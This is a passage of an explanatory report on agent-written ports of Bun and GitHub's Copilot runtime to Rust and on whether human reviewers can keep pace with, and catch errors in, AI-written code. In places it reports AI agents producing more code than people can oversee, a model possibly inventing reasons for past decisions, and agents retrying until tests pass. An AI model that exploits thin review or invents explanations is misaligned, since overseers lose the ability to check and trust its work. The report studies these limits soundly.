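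Sumner also didn't rely on the tests alone. The Rust compiler rules out many of the memory errors that the suite had missed in Zig, at least in the roughly 96% of the code that doesn't switch off some of its guarantees. Two AI reviewers checked every line, and Sumner read some of the code himself, so Kelley's "unreviewed" is fair only if it means that no person reviewed most of it. But none of these checks helped much with the block size, which was 64 instead of 2,048, an error that a compiler can't detect.

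The results in use are encouraging. Sumner reported in July that the new version fixed 128 bugs reproducible in the last Zig release. In one test that bundled the same project 2,000 times, the old version's memory use climbed to 6,745 megabytes, while the new version's levelled off at about 609. Prisma, a company that had struggled with memory leaks in Bun, found in testing that the Rust version handled the same failures. After the merge, the team ran 11 rounds of AI security review and began continuously fuzzing Bun's parsers, which means running them on generated inputs. After 100 billion runs, fuzzing had led to about 15 proposed fixes, which people reviewed.

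Later figures are larger but harder to interpret. According to *Bun 1.4* (2026), by Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, the first stable release in Rust, on August 20, fixed over 2,900 issues. But that total goes back to version 1.3.0, so it includes fixes the team made while Bun was still in Zig. An October update, announced in *Bun v1.4.3* (Sumner, 2026), fixed 166 issues. Neither total separates faults that the port introduced from older ones, so 19 is best treated as a minimum. Kelley argues that some of the improvements Sumner lists, such as part of the reduction in Bun's file size, came from ordinary engineering that the team could have done in Zig.

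The port's most important user is Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent, which has run on it since June 17. Sumner says that Claude Code started 10% faster on Linux and that otherwise "barely anyone noticed". Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, found the unreleased Bun version number and the names of 563 Rust files in his own copy of Claude Code. His check confirms that Anthropic shipped the port to a very large number of people. It is weaker evidence that the port is correct, because Claude Code uses only some of Bun's features, and someone could use it all year without running the page-refreshing code that broke.

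Sumner and Kelley also disagree about whether Bun's team fuzzed the old version. Sumner says his team was already fuzzing it around the clock. Kelley says the Bun team told Zig's developers on calls that it wasn't fuzzing anything. Both could be true of different periods, and neither post includes evidence that would settle the matter. The answer affects how much the port proves. If years of fuzzing had failed to get rid of the memory bugs, changing the language was a reasonable next step. If nobody had tried fuzzing, Bun may have skipped a remedy that required much less work, which is close to Kelley's view that bugs disappear when a team spends time removing them.

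Neither man is a neutral witness. Sumner's employer sells the model that did the work. Bun used to give Zig's foundation $60,000 a year but stopped after Anthropic bought Bun. Kelley says he was glad to see Bun leave, but his post is openly hostile to Sumner.

### Who understands Bun now?

Sumner chose a literal translation partly so that his team could still maintain the result. He shows one function in both languages, and the two versions match almost line for line, including the comments. He argues that anyone who understood the Zig code understands the Rust code. In Naur's terms, the team kept its theory of the program when the text changed.

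That argument applies to the code as it was merged, and the code has changed quickly since then. Shortly before the August release, Piirainen, a disappointed user, counted the previous month's commits in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*. About 15,800 came from Bun's own AI bot, 1,600 from another automated account and 790 from Sumner. The project also had more than 5,000 open pull requests. Piirainen quotes Sumner as saying that most of these now came from Claude prompting Claude, while six months earlier they came from people prompting Claude.

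Commit counts are a crude measure, since bots commit often and in small steps. Even so, a team's understanding of a program soon goes out of date if the team doesn't keep up with the changes. Bun's maintainers may have lost more understanding of their code during the months of agent-written changes after the port than in the port itself.

### GitHub's port of the Copilot runtime

The Copilot runtime is the program that manages sessions, calls models and runs tools for GitHub's coding agents. Products such as the code editor VS Code depend on it. GitHub wanted to move it from TypeScript to Rust so that programs in six languages could include it directly, without the extra software TypeScript needs to run. Stephen Toub, an engineer at Microsoft, led the work. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) describes a rewrite of this size as unaffordable before agents.

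His team replaced the old system gradually, with no single switchover day. According to Engineer's Codex, the team ported one component per pull request, merged each directly into the main version, and shipped 135 releases during the port. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) puts the total at 128 pull requests over about 14.5 weeks, with automated tests and human review. A bridge called N-API let the remaining TypeScript and the new Rust call each other, and customers ran a mixture of the two for most of the port.

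GitHub advertised the Rust migration of its Copilot runtime as the work of one engineer and a team of agents, and said that it had retained the quality of the code. Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, calls the claim about one engineer true only in a narrow sense, because the engineer, Toub, had teammates who reviewed the work and built the connections to other languages. Jovanović also says that no human read all 800,000 lines.

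This is unsurprising given the amount of code. The 128 pull requests averaged more than 6,000 lines each, for a total of 800,000. Toub estimated his own time at about three weeks. To read every line in three 40-hour weeks, he would have had to read more than 6,600 lines an hour and do nothing else. His teammates could share the reading, but human review of a 6,000-line pull request can mean anything from carefully reading the difficult parts to glancing at the description and test results.

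Engineer's Codex reports large improvements in startup time and memory use but doesn't count regressions, so readers can't tell from it whether GitHub's method broke less than Bun's. GitHub did remain cautious about the mode with the largest speed gains, in which another program runs the Rust code inside itself. In October, customers still had to switch that mode on.

### All at once or piece by piece

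| | Bun | Copilot runtime |
|---|---|---|
| Languages | Zig to Rust | TypeScript to Rust |
| Size of the new code | 1,009,272 lines added | over 800,000 lines |
| Merged as | one change | 128 pull requests |
| Time | 11 days | about 14.5 weeks |
| Cost of the models | about $165,000 | about $120,000 |
| Releases during the port | none in Rust | 135 |

Sumner preferred to replace everything at once because a gradual port needs temporary code to connect the old parts to the new. Somebody has to write that code, it can have its own faults, and the team may never delete it. He had learned this from an earlier port he did by hand. Faster ports also make his approach more practical. Nobody could stop other work for the year a full port used to take, but most teams could tolerate a pause of 11 days.

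The drawback is that no part of the new system gets real use until all of it exists. If something then breaks, the cause could be anywhere in a million lines. The team can only revert the whole system, and reverting gets harder each day as they build on the new version.

When a system is ported gradually, engineers can usually trace a failure to the part they replaced last. Suppose the company from the late-fee example ports its billing system one routine at a time, and the cross-checking program in accounts starts to reject fees the night after the late-fee routine changes. An engineer would know where to look and could restore the old routine before morning. If the company had replaced the whole billing system that day, the same rejections might have had dozens of causes. Neither method would reveal the lost exemption for accounts opened before 1991, because no program reports an error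 when it is missing.

Bun's approach was closer to GitHub's than it first appears, because Bun's team wrote the port all at once but released it in stages. After the merge in May, anyone could try a test version. Claude Code adopted the port in June, and the stable release followed in August. Users found regressions during those three months, while the last Zig version was still recommended. Most of the safety in GitHub's method comes from exposing a few changes at a time to real use, and a team can get part of that benefit from a slow release.

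Andreas Kling worked in much smaller pieces when he moved part of the Ladybird web browser to Rust. As Willison recounts, Kling chose a fairly self-contained, extensively tested section of the browser's JavaScript engine, decided the order of work himself, and steered the agents with hundreds of small prompts. He also required the old and new code to produce byte-for-byte identical output. The port took two weeks and produced about 25,000 lines, a fortieth of Bun's diff. One person could plausibly read that much, and Kling had made most of the decisions in it.

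The gradual method seems the better default for a system that nobody understands. It limits how much can go wrong before someone notices, and a team that doesn't know what depends on a routine will learn something each time it replaces one. But the method requires a system that can be divided into components, and a neglected old system often can't be. Finding where to divide it may take knowledge that the team has lost.

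### Both teams knew the old system

These ports are favourable cases, and they don't show that agents can safely rewrite a system whose maintainers no longer understand it. Sumner had written the first version of Bun and knew which patterns in the Zig code were deliberate, so he could decide in three hours how to translate them. He could also judge whether a reviewing agent's objection to a line was right. GitHub's engineers were developing the Copilot runtime throughout the port and could ask one another what a component was for.

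Both teams also had strong tests. Bun had more than a million checks, built up over years by developers who knew what the program should do. Their users are mostly programmers, who notice a crash, work out how to reproduce it and report it the same day. Very few people who receive a bill with a late fee would do any of this.

A literal translation would also do less for the late-fee team than it did for Bun's, because it preserves a team's existing understanding of the code and this team has almost none. Engineer's Codex, which is otherwise enthusiastic about rewrites, concedes that agents miss the old system's hidden behaviour. The late-fee team could copy Sumner's whole procedure, with a porting guide, two reviewing agents for every line and a compiler to supply the work queue, but nobody on the team could read a sample of the result and recognise that something important was missing.

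## How much AI-written code can people review?

The usual estimate is that a person reading code closely enough to find faults covers a few hundred lines an hour. This estimate is old, and the evidence for it is weaker than its wide use suggests. But at any plausible reading speed, a small team could not read a million-line change as fast as agents can write it.

### Where the few-hundred-line rule comes from

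Code review began as a formal meeting. In the inspections Michael Fagan described in 1976, a moderator led a small group through the code with checklists (Kamalı, Haratian et al., *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI*, 2026). Someone had to verify every correction before the code could move on. Fagan reported that inspections caught up to 80% of errors before testing began.

Inspections also took a lot of staff time. Almost 20 years later, Porter et al. observed that one release of Lucent's 5ESS telephone switch, with about half a million added or changed lines, could require roughly 1,500 inspections. Each involved four or more people and covered about 330 lines on average. Other researchers found that reviewers discovered most faults while preparing alone for the inspection meeting, and teams gradually stopped holding the meetings.

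The advice to review 200 to 400 lines at a time comes from a study at Cisco that ended in May 2006. According to CMCrossroads' *code review* page, 50 developers spent ten months reviewing every change to the company's teleconferencing software. CMCrossroads' *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, a summary by the people who ran the study, calls 200 lines a good limit and 400 the maximum, and recommends reading fewer than 500 lines an hour. Conley's blog post quotes the study as finding that reviewers who read fewer than 400 lines an hour found more defects per line than average, while those who read more than 450 did worse than average in 87% of cases. A Dr. Dobb's magazine review of the study's book puts the best results at 300 lines an hour or less and says effectiveness drops sharply after about an hour.

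People usually put more confidence in these numbers than they should. The study covered one product at one company, and Cisco ran it with SmartBear, which sells the review tool the developers used. It measured defects found per line because nobody knows how many defects real code contains, so a low rate could mean either careless reading or good code. Finding defects may also cause slower reading, rather than the other way around, because reviewers have to stop and write up each defect.

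The totals raise another doubt. The study covered 2,500 reviews and 3.2 million lines, an average of 1,280 lines per review. Reviews within the recommended maximum of 400 lines could account for at most one million of those lines. So unless the study counted lines in some unusual way, at least two thirds of the code went through larger reviews.

### A million lines at 400 lines an hour

Still, 400 lines an hour is reasonable for a rough estimate. At that speed, the 1,009,272 lines of the Bun port would take about 2,520 hours to read. A reviewer reading four hours a day, which is generous if attention fades after one hour, would need about 630 working days, or two and a half years.

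| | Bun | Copilot runtime |
|---|---|---|
| Lines | 1,009,272 | about 800,000 |
| Reading time at 400 lines an hour | about 2,520 hours | about 2,000 hours |
| One reviewer, four hours a day | about 630 days | about 500 days |
| Reviewers needed to keep up with the port | about 57 | about 7 |

The last row is the most useful. GitHub's port was almost as large as Bun's but took about 14.5 weeks instead of 11 days, so seven engineers could in principle have read all of it as it arrived. No team the size of Bun's could have read Bun's port in 11 days.

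At 500 lines an hour, reading Bun's port would still take about 2,020 hours, and at 300 it would take about 3,360. These figures count only the new code. Checking whether a port preserves the old behaviour also requires reading the original, and Bun's original had more than half a million lines.

### When changes arrive faster than people review them

Most teams face a steady stream of smaller changes, which can also overwhelm reviewers. Suppose a team can review 20 pull requests a day but produces 24 with agents. The backlog grows by four a day. After 50 working days, 200 pull requests are waiting, and a new one will wait ten working days for review.

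If *a* changes arrive each day and reviewers can finish only *r*, the backlog after *t* days is (*a* − *r*) × *t*, which keeps growing as long as those rates hold. In practice, reviewers end up spending less time on each change, or the team turns changes away or merges some of them unread.

Delays become serious before the team reaches its limit, because changes arrive unevenly and some take longer to review than others. In the simplest standard model of a queue, with random arrivals and random review times, if the team can review *r* changes a day and *a* arrive, a change takes an average of 1/(*r* − *a*) days from submission to the end of review. If the team can review 20 a day, the average is a quarter of a day when 16 arrive, half a day when 18 arrive and a full day when 19 arrive. Increasing submissions from 16 to 19 a day, which is less than a fifth, quadruples the average time even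 though reviewers read as carefully as before.

### What the companies' data show

In 2026, three companies that collect data from software teams published figures that fit this model fairly well. All three sell products related to the problem they describe, and none could randomly assign AI tools to teams.

The largest increases are in Faros' *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026), which uses two years of data from 22,000 developers. For each team, Faros compared the two quarters with the least AI use and the two with the most. In the quarters with the most AI use, the median wait for a first review was 156.6% longer, and the median time in review was 441.5% longer. Pull requests were 51.3% larger on average, and teams merged 31.3% more of them without any review by a person or an AI.

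The time in review comes from the systems teams use to track tasks, so it includes the hours when a task sits in the review stage and nobody is looking at it. Reviewers didn't necessarily spend five times as long reading. In the queueing model, waiting can rise this steeply after a modest increase in work, and Faros found that each developer merged only 16.2% more pull requests.

The rise in unreviewed merges is also hard to interpret, because Faros doesn't give the starting level. If the 31.3% refers to the number of such merges, part of the increase reflects the larger number of merges overall, and the unreviewed share rose by only about 13%. Comparing each team with itself removes differences between teams, but it can't separate the effect of AI from the effects of everything else that changed over the same two years.

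LinearB's *2026 Software Engineering Benchmarks Report* (2026) compares types of pull request instead, using 8.1 million of them from 4,800 teams. These are the levels that a quarter of each type exceeded:

| | Written by an agent | Written with AI help | Written without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size in lines | 293 | 408 | 157 |
| Wait for a reviewer | 1,055 min | 496 min | 201 min |
| Time from start of review to merge | 382 min | 194 min | 252 min |

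Three quarters of the agents' pull requests were therefore within Cisco's 400-line maximum, yet many waited more than 17 hours for a reviewer, so size alone probably doesn't explain the wait. LinearB suggests that people may be unsure who owns such a change. Busy reviewers may also be sensibly starting with the work that is more likely to be merged. Larridin, another vendor, quotes LinearB's finding that teams merged only 32.7% of AI-generated pull requests within 30 days, compared with 84.4% of manual ones.

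Pull requests written with AI help were much larger than unassisted ones, but were merged faster once review began. LinearB thinks reviewers may be scanning them for high-level problems instead of evaluating everything. That would be one way for reviewers to get through an overloaded queue, but review time doesn't measure how closely they read the code.

CircleCI, which runs automated builds and tests, measured activity before and after code is merged. *The 2026 State of Software Delivery* (2026), based on 28 million runs in September 2025, found that the median team's activity on development branches was up 15% from a year earlier, while activity on the main version was down 7%. In the *2026 Q2 State of Software Delivery Report* (2026), branch activity was growing by 7.7% a year and activity on the main version was flat. CircleCI blames large, untrusted changes that create review backlogs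 and complicated failures.

But these figures count runs of an automated process, not releases, as Bowley points out in *More code, less delivery*. If an agent needs five attempts to pass the tests, it adds five runs to its branch and perhaps one to the main version. CircleCI's data are consistent with review being the bottleneck, but also with agents retrying a lot.

### Public projects give a mixed picture

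Human review of agent-written pull requests has become more common in public GitHub projects. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that more than half of the agent-written pull requests merged in mid-2025 had received no human review. By early 2026 that share had fallen to about 14%, roughly the same as for human-written pull requests.

This conflicts with Faros less than it seems to, because Faros counted all pull requests at its customers, and agents had opened fewer than 1% of them on their own. Agarwal and colleagues' result also depends on who counts as a reviewer. For 40.1% of the agents' pull requests, the developer who had asked for the change was the only person who examined it. If that developer counts as an independent reviewer, agents' work gets more independent review than people's work does; otherwise it gets less.

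The researchers concluded that such data can't explain what is happening, so they turned to what programmers say about it. They used a language model to label passages in a sample of 3,100 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads, then worked out by hand how the claims fit together. The resulting theory has 67 relationships. In the theory's central chain, more code increases the review load, which leads reviewers to read less deeply and miss faults they would otherwise have caught. One engineer said of colleagues with 200 AI-written pull requests to review in a single work cycle that "they're skimming, not reading".

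Careful review is one of the ways a team learns its own system, so if reviewers skim, comprehension debt builds up and they are less able to review the next change. This effect is slower, but it matters more for code that nobody understands. Programmers also complain of having to reconstruct what an AI-written change was for before they can judge it. All of this comes from people's opinions, and the sample favours early adopters and vendors with something to sell. Agarwal and colleagues present their account as a theory for others to test, though it fits the experiments in which people learned less from code they had not worked through themselves.

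AI help can make code review faster. In *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) studied 1.02 million reviewed pull requests in 207 open-source projects, before and after the projects began to use AI reviewers. Reviews became significantly faster in the 78% of projects that either adopted AI reviewers gradually or began using them heavily only once agents arrived. In one of these groups, the time from opening a pull request to a decision fell from 10.4 to 5.9 days per thousand lines. Review speed did not change significantly in the other projects, which had relied heavily on an earlier generation of AI reviewers.

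But dividing by the number of lines makes waits look shorter for large changes. A two-day wait comes to 20 days per thousand lines for a 100-line change, but only 5 for a 400-line change. Reviews involving agents tended to cover larger changes, so some of the apparent gain may come from the division.

Zhong and colleagues also counted warning signs of poor review, such as missing descriptions or long delays. These were more common when AI took part, mainly because one of the signs is the same reviewer handling at least half of an author's pull requests. An AI reviewer that a project runs on every pull request will trigger that sign automatically, so the sign is weak evidence of poor review.

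More worryingly, in most of the reviews that an agent started or that involved several agents, the agent posted a summary of the change and a person answered with one short comment. One person wrote of a bug fix, "I cannot reproduce the bug, but the change looks very reasonable to me," and the project then merged it. That may have been the right decision, but a team that gets faster this way does so mostly by reading less.

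### Nine pull requests from one flight

The most detailed first-hand account comes from Microsoft, whose .NET team maintains a platform used by more than seven million developers a month. The platform's core repository, dotnet/runtime, has over 14 million lines. Between May 2025 and March 2026, maintainers asked GitHub's agent for 878 pull requests in that repository. They merged 535 and closed 253 without merging.

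Stephen Toub, who also led the port of the Copilot runtime, wrote the account. In January 2026 he opened nine pull requests from his phone during a cross-country flight. He estimated that each needed at least 30 to 60 minutes of careful review, so in a few hours he had created five to nine hours of work for his colleagues. A week later, three were still open despite his reminders.

Line count is a poor measure of that work. The nine pull requests added about 9,600 lines, which would take 24 hours to read at 400 lines an hour, but one accounted for 8,359 of them. The other eight would take about three hours to read. Toub's estimate leaves plenty of time to think about those eight, but far too little to read every line of the largest.

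The team doesn't seem to have lowered its standards. The agent's merged pull requests received a median of 10 comments, compared with 7 for people's. Maintainers later reversed 3 of the 535, or 0.6%, compared with 0.8% of other merged changes. This is encouraging, although the reversal rate only includes faults that somebody noticed and chose to fix by reversing the change.

But much of the reviewing fell to a few people. Ten reviewers wrote 61% of all comments on the agent's pull requests, and Toub and one colleague wrote 36% of the human feedback. Toub worries that the agent's output would drop significantly if these reviewers burned out. He sees three choices when agents produce more than people can review: ask for less, review faster, or accept lower quality. He refuses to accept lower quality and thinks asking for less would waste the agent's potential, so his team is trying to review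 faster with AI help.

### Can a team review more?

CircleCI and Faros both recommend smaller changes, which are easier to follow and to reverse. But splitting a change doesn't reduce the total amount of code. If the Bun port were split into 200-line pull requests, there would be about 5,000 of them, and they would still take 2,520 hours to read. Splitting can also make it harder to see how a change works as a whole. In dotnet/runtime, maintainers merged 80% of the agent's smallest changes and 64% of those between 101 and 500 lines, but 72% of those over 1,000 lines, many of which were probably mechanical. Toub concludes that a task's clarity matters more than its size.

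Better tools can save reviewers a lot of time. In *Agentic Code Review*, Osmani (2026) says some of his open-source projects receive more pull requests in a day than he could read carefully in an evening. He has agents sort them by risk, spends a few minutes on those that look safe, and reads the risky ones carefully. This makes better use of his attention but doesn't increase how much he can read. Even a tool that doubled reading speed would leave one reviewer with 315 days of work on the Bun port.

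Osmani also wants agents to record what they were trying to do and which alternatives they rejected, so that reviewers don't have to work it out. That should help with new code, but it can't supply reasons that nobody recorded for the old code.

More reviewers would help only if they understood the system. The .NET team went from 12 people reviewing the agent's work in May 2025 to 80 in February 2026, but it could draw on many engineers who already worked on the system. The late-fee team has no such engineers, and new reviewers would know no more about the billing system than the current team does. Faros argues against adding reviewers and wants agents to test and correct their work before a person sees it. That reduces the number of obvious faults, but the person reviewing the code still wouldn't understand the billing system.

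One of Toub's examples shows how much a reviewer's knowledge matters. Someone had proposed that .NET reject certain odd-looking search patterns that it accepted. The agent made the change cleanly, in the right places, and updated the tests. When Toub looked at those updates, he realised that the old tests recorded a deliberate decision, and he closed both the pull request and the proposal. To catch this, he needed tests that preserved the decision and enough familiarity with the project to see that it was deliberate.

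The late-fee routine has neither. Reviewing the port properly could take a week because most of what the reviewer needs to find out is missing from the code, not because of the routine's size. For a team in this position, asking agents for fewer changes is a better option than Toub's account suggests, since it leaves time to find that information.

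## Do human reviewers catch the errors in AI-written code?

A team that asks its agents for fewer changes can spend more time reviewing each one, but careful reviewers still miss errors. Researchers know a good deal about what reviewers comment on but much less about what they miss. The most informative study of AI-written changes used maintainers who knew their projects well, and even they rejected about a third of the human-written changes their projects had already accepted.

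### What reviews found before AI

In 2012, Microsoft's programmers and managers most often gave finding defects as their main reason for reviewing code. Bacchelli and Bird, in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, checked this against 570 review comments from teams across the company. Only 14% were about defects, and most of those concerned small logic errors, such as a forgotten case. Twice as many suggested improvements, such as making code clearer or removing unused lines.

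The reviewers' main difficulty was understanding the change. One senior developer said the hardest thing was "understanding the reason of the change", and programmers rated finding defects as the goal that required the most understanding. This probably explains the pattern in the comments, because a reviewer who only partly understands a change can still suggest a better name for a variable.

Other researchers found similar proportions. Mäntylä and Lassenius (2009), in *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, classified 759 findings from nine industrial reviews and 23 student reviews. Three quarters of the findings did not affect the software's visible behavior, and fixing them only made the code easier to understand or modify. *Modern Code Reviews in Open-source Projects* found the same proportion among more than 1,400 changes that developers made during review in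 two open-source projects.

These findings are useful, especially for software that a team will maintain for decades, but they don't show how many defects reviewers missed. If reviewers report 20 findings, five of them functional faults, those five may be all the faults in the change or only a tenth of them.

Measuring a catch rate requires knowing where all the faults are, which usually means planting them. Oertel and colleagues did this in the comprehension experiment described earlier, and participants found 66.9% of the planted faults in code they had never seen. That is close to an older estimate by Boehm and Basili, cited by Mäntylä and Lassenius, that reviews catch 60% of a product's defects. The experiment's conditions were favourable, because the code consisted of single functions and the participants knew they were looking for faults. A reviewer with a long pull request and no particular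 reason to suspect faults may well do worse.

### How well do reviewers judge AI-written changes?

Few controlled experiments have tested this, and most of them use short pieces of code. One of the larger ones, *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026), had 385 participants. Each person reviewed a set of changes that included a proposed revision, the kind of suggestion that a reviewer on GitHub can accept with one click. The researchers varied whether the revision was correct, how complex the code was, and whether a label attributed the revision to a person or an AI.

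People accepted incorrect revisions more often when the code was complex. The experiment detected no effect from the AI label. This is fairly good evidence about false acceptance, meaning approval of an incorrect change, because the researchers knew which revisions were wrong. But judging one suggested revision is much easier than judging a pull request across many files, and the experiment did not test the effect of the errors agents typically make.

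METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, studied patches (proposed fixes) that AI agents wrote for SWE-bench Verified. This benchmark consists of 500 real issues from open-source projects and counts a patch as correct if it passes a set of tests. Four active maintainers of three of these projects reviewed 296 patches by five models, 265 of which had passed the tests. They decided whether they would merge each patch, without being told whether a person or an AI had written it.

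The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore treated 68% as a perfect score, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the agents' patches that passed the tests.

The baseline is uncertain because it comes from only 47 human patches. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, which would put the adjusted score for a model with 34% of its patches accepted anywhere from 62% down to 42%. The main result would hold either way, but "roughly half" is a loose estimate.

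Maintainers rejected some patches over style or project conventions. They rejected others because they thought the patch failed to solve the problem or broke other code, although it had passed the tests. If the maintainers were right, reviewers who know a project catch errors that tests miss. But nobody checked their verdicts independently, and their treatment of the human patches shows how much such verdicts can vary.

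The study also can't show how many errors the maintainers missed, because nobody planted errors or tracked the accepted patches in use. The maintainers couldn't run the projects' usual automated checks, and the agents had no chance to respond to criticism. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. Agents have improved much since then, so a current one would probably have more of its patches accepted. The study has no data on whether its remaining errors would be easier or harder to spot.

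### Errors that get past review

Another way to judge reviewers is to see what goes wrong after they approve a change. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) used data from one company to check whether each merged pull request was followed within seven days by a bug fix from the same author in the same repository. It compared AI-labelled pull requests with others by the same author in the same month, and adjusted for size.

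Bug fixes followed AI-labelled pull requests 5.3 percentage points more often than other pull requests, against a base rate of 45.5%. But people who submitted AI-labelled work were also busier. New features followed their AI-labelled pull requests 4.8 points more often, which defects shouldn't cause. After the researchers adjusted for this higher activity, the difference in bug fixes was 0.3 points, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.78). Together, the difference and p-value imply a margin of error of about two points in either direction.

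So there was no sign that more errors were getting through in AI-labelled work. But the measure is crude, because bug fixes followed nearly half of all pull requests, whether or not the two were related, and so many unrelated fixes could hide a modest rise in real errors. The .NET maintainers' records also show no sign of more errors getting through, since the maintainers reverted the agent's merged changes about as rarely as people's.

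Neither result reveals how good the reviewers were. The number of errors that escape depends on how many the code contained to begin with. If a share *f* of submitted changes are faulty and reviewers catch a share *d* of those, then the share that are faulty and get through is

*f* × (1 − *d*)

The number of faulty changes that get through review doesn't by itself show how well reviewers catch them. Suppose people submit 100 changes, 10 of them faulty, and reviewers catch half of the faulty ones. Five get through. If agents submit 100 changes, 20 of them faulty, and reviewers catch three quarters of the faulty ones, five also get through, even though reviewers caught a larger share of the agents' faulty changes. Five would also get through if the agents' code were as reliable as people's and reviewers caught half of its faulty changes too.

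Counting follow-up fixes also misses any error that nobody notices within a week or two, such as a late fee that is a cent too high.

### Does AI-written code look better than it is?

In *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, the software engineering researcher Diomidis Spinellis argues that errors in AI-written code are unusually hard to see. People make mistakes for many reasons, such as tiredness, overconfidence or misreading the specification, and a reviewer who thinks differently will often notice them. But a language model produces likely sequences of text, so its code tends to look right even when it is wrong. Spinellis bases this argument on how models work and on general psychology, not on data about code review.

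There is some evidence that the way AI-written code is presented influences how much of it people adopt. Li, Treude and Turel (2025), in *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?*, showed 173 programmers AI-written solutions to a programming problem, with or without AI-written comments. The comments affected how much of the solution people adopted, regardless of their expertise. Comments don't change what code does, but they can help a reader understand it. The researchers measured how similar people's submissions were to the AI's solution, not whether people had accepted errors.

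Programmers' reports partly contradict Spinellis. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2026), a review of 126 studies, describes a survey in which 34 practitioners and researchers said that most kinds of bug in AI-written code were easy to identify. The difficult ones were misunderstandings of the task, unconfirmed assumptions and forgotten edge cases, which resemble the errors people make. This suggests that how easily a bug is caught depends more on the kind of error than on whether a person or an AI made it. But people can only report on bugs they eventually noticed, so the most plausible-looking errors would be missing from their answers.

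*More Code, Less Reuse* (Huang, Jaisri and colleagues, 2026), the study people cite most readily on this point, is about duplication. It examined 3,858 pull requests to Python projects, some by people and some by agents. In the project with the most pull requests, it scored how closely each pull request's new functions resembled existing ones and kept only the highest score. These scores averaged 0.287 for agents and 0.153 for people, a ratio of 1.87.

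Duplicated code can work at first. If an agent adds a second function for cutting off fractions of a cent, both versions will give the same answer until somebody corrects one and misses the other. The score doesn't measure the amount of duplication, so the result doesn't mean that agents wrote 1.87 times as much duplicate code. The result also comes from a single project.

Huang and colleagues then labelled reviewers' comments across all the projects by emotion, using a language model trained for the task. Comments on agents' pull requests were more often neutral, joyful or sad, while comments on people's pull requests more often showed anger, disgust, fear or surprise. The researchers infer that reviewers are less careful when code looks plausible, and so overlook the duplication.

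The data don't support a conclusion that strong. Reviewers may see no point in getting angry at an agent. The researchers didn't test whether reviewers were milder about the pull requests that contained more duplication, which their explanation predicts. The emotion model was trained on ordinary English, where "this kills the process" might sound more alarming than it does in a code review. The human-written comparison group may also include pull requests created by agents. Huang and colleagues took their data from AIDev, a public collection of pull requests, and *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) removed 1,044 pull requests from its human-written sample because agents had created them. Such mislabelling would tend to hide differences between the groups, so the real ones may be larger.

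GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here's how to review them* overstates the finding when it says the research showed that reviewers "actually feel better about approving" agent-written code. Huang and colleagues measured the tone of comments, not how reviewers felt about approving. GitHub's practical advice is still sound. It tells reviewers to search the repository for an existing equivalent whenever an agent adds a helper function, and to follow the most important path through a change from input to output instead of scanning everything.

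### Nobody to question

A reviewer who doesn't understand a human colleague's change can ask the colleague about it. At Microsoft, Bacchelli and Bird found that reviewers talked to the author in person 20% to 40% of the time. If an agent wrote the change, the reviewer can ask the person who requested it, who may not know the answer, or prompt a model, whose output may be an invented reason for a decision that nobody made.

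In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 29.3% of respondents named unclear ownership as a reason to pause the review of an AI-written pull request, and 14.6% did so for a human-written one. If some uncertainty remained at the end of the review, 43.9% said they would block an AI-written change, while 19.4% said they would block a human-written one.

Rahman and colleagues also cite an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code went through more rounds of review than human-written code. Reviewers might need more rounds because they can't get clear answers, because they find more faults, or because they ask for more changes when repeated requests don't tire an agent. None of this evidence shows whether reviewers miss more errors when there is no author to consult.

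When AI ports old code, the lack of a human author to question probably matters less than it seems to. A colleague porting the late-fee routine by hand also wouldn't have known why accounts opened before 1991 pay nothing, but might have asked the accounts department and could then have told the reviewer.

### Do reviewers trust agents too much?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes evidence of it in aviation, medical diagnosis and other fields. In one randomised experiment, 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions while annotating data. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, or when they viewed AI favourably. Rejecting a pull request takes more effort than approving it, so code reviewers might show the same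 bias.

Most experiments with programmers have not found that reviewers check code less carefully when they think AI wrote it. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eye movements of 32 practitioners from 20 organisations as they reviewed four short Python files. People had written all of the code, but labels attributed some passages to a fictional AI tool. Reviewers spent longer looking at the labelled passages, up to 60% longer where the code was more complex, and scanned them just as thoroughly as the others.

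The labels also showed the prompt that had supposedly produced the code. Fourteen participants used the prompts in their review, so some of the extra time may have gone into comparing prompt and code. Khojah and colleagues planted faults in the files but didn't measure who found them. Their result is therefore about attention, and a reviewer can look at a faulty line for a long time without seeing what is wrong.

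Two other studies summarised by Rahman and colleagues also suggest that people are wary of machine-written code. In an eye-tracking and brain-imaging study, 37 students accepted pull requests slightly less often when they were labelled as machine-written. In the other study, 28 students working on code from a language model put more effort into some kinds of checking, and performed better, when they knew where it came from. Of the practitioners Rahman and colleagues surveyed, 64.9% reported less initial trust in AI-written pull requests than in human-written ones.

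All of these are first impressions, formed in a single session or reported in a questionnaire. Reviewers at work see agents' changes every day for months, and their behaviour seems to shift. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests on GitHub in 2025. They sorted each person's reviews by date and compared the earliest with the latest:

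| | Earliest tenth of reviews | Latest tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

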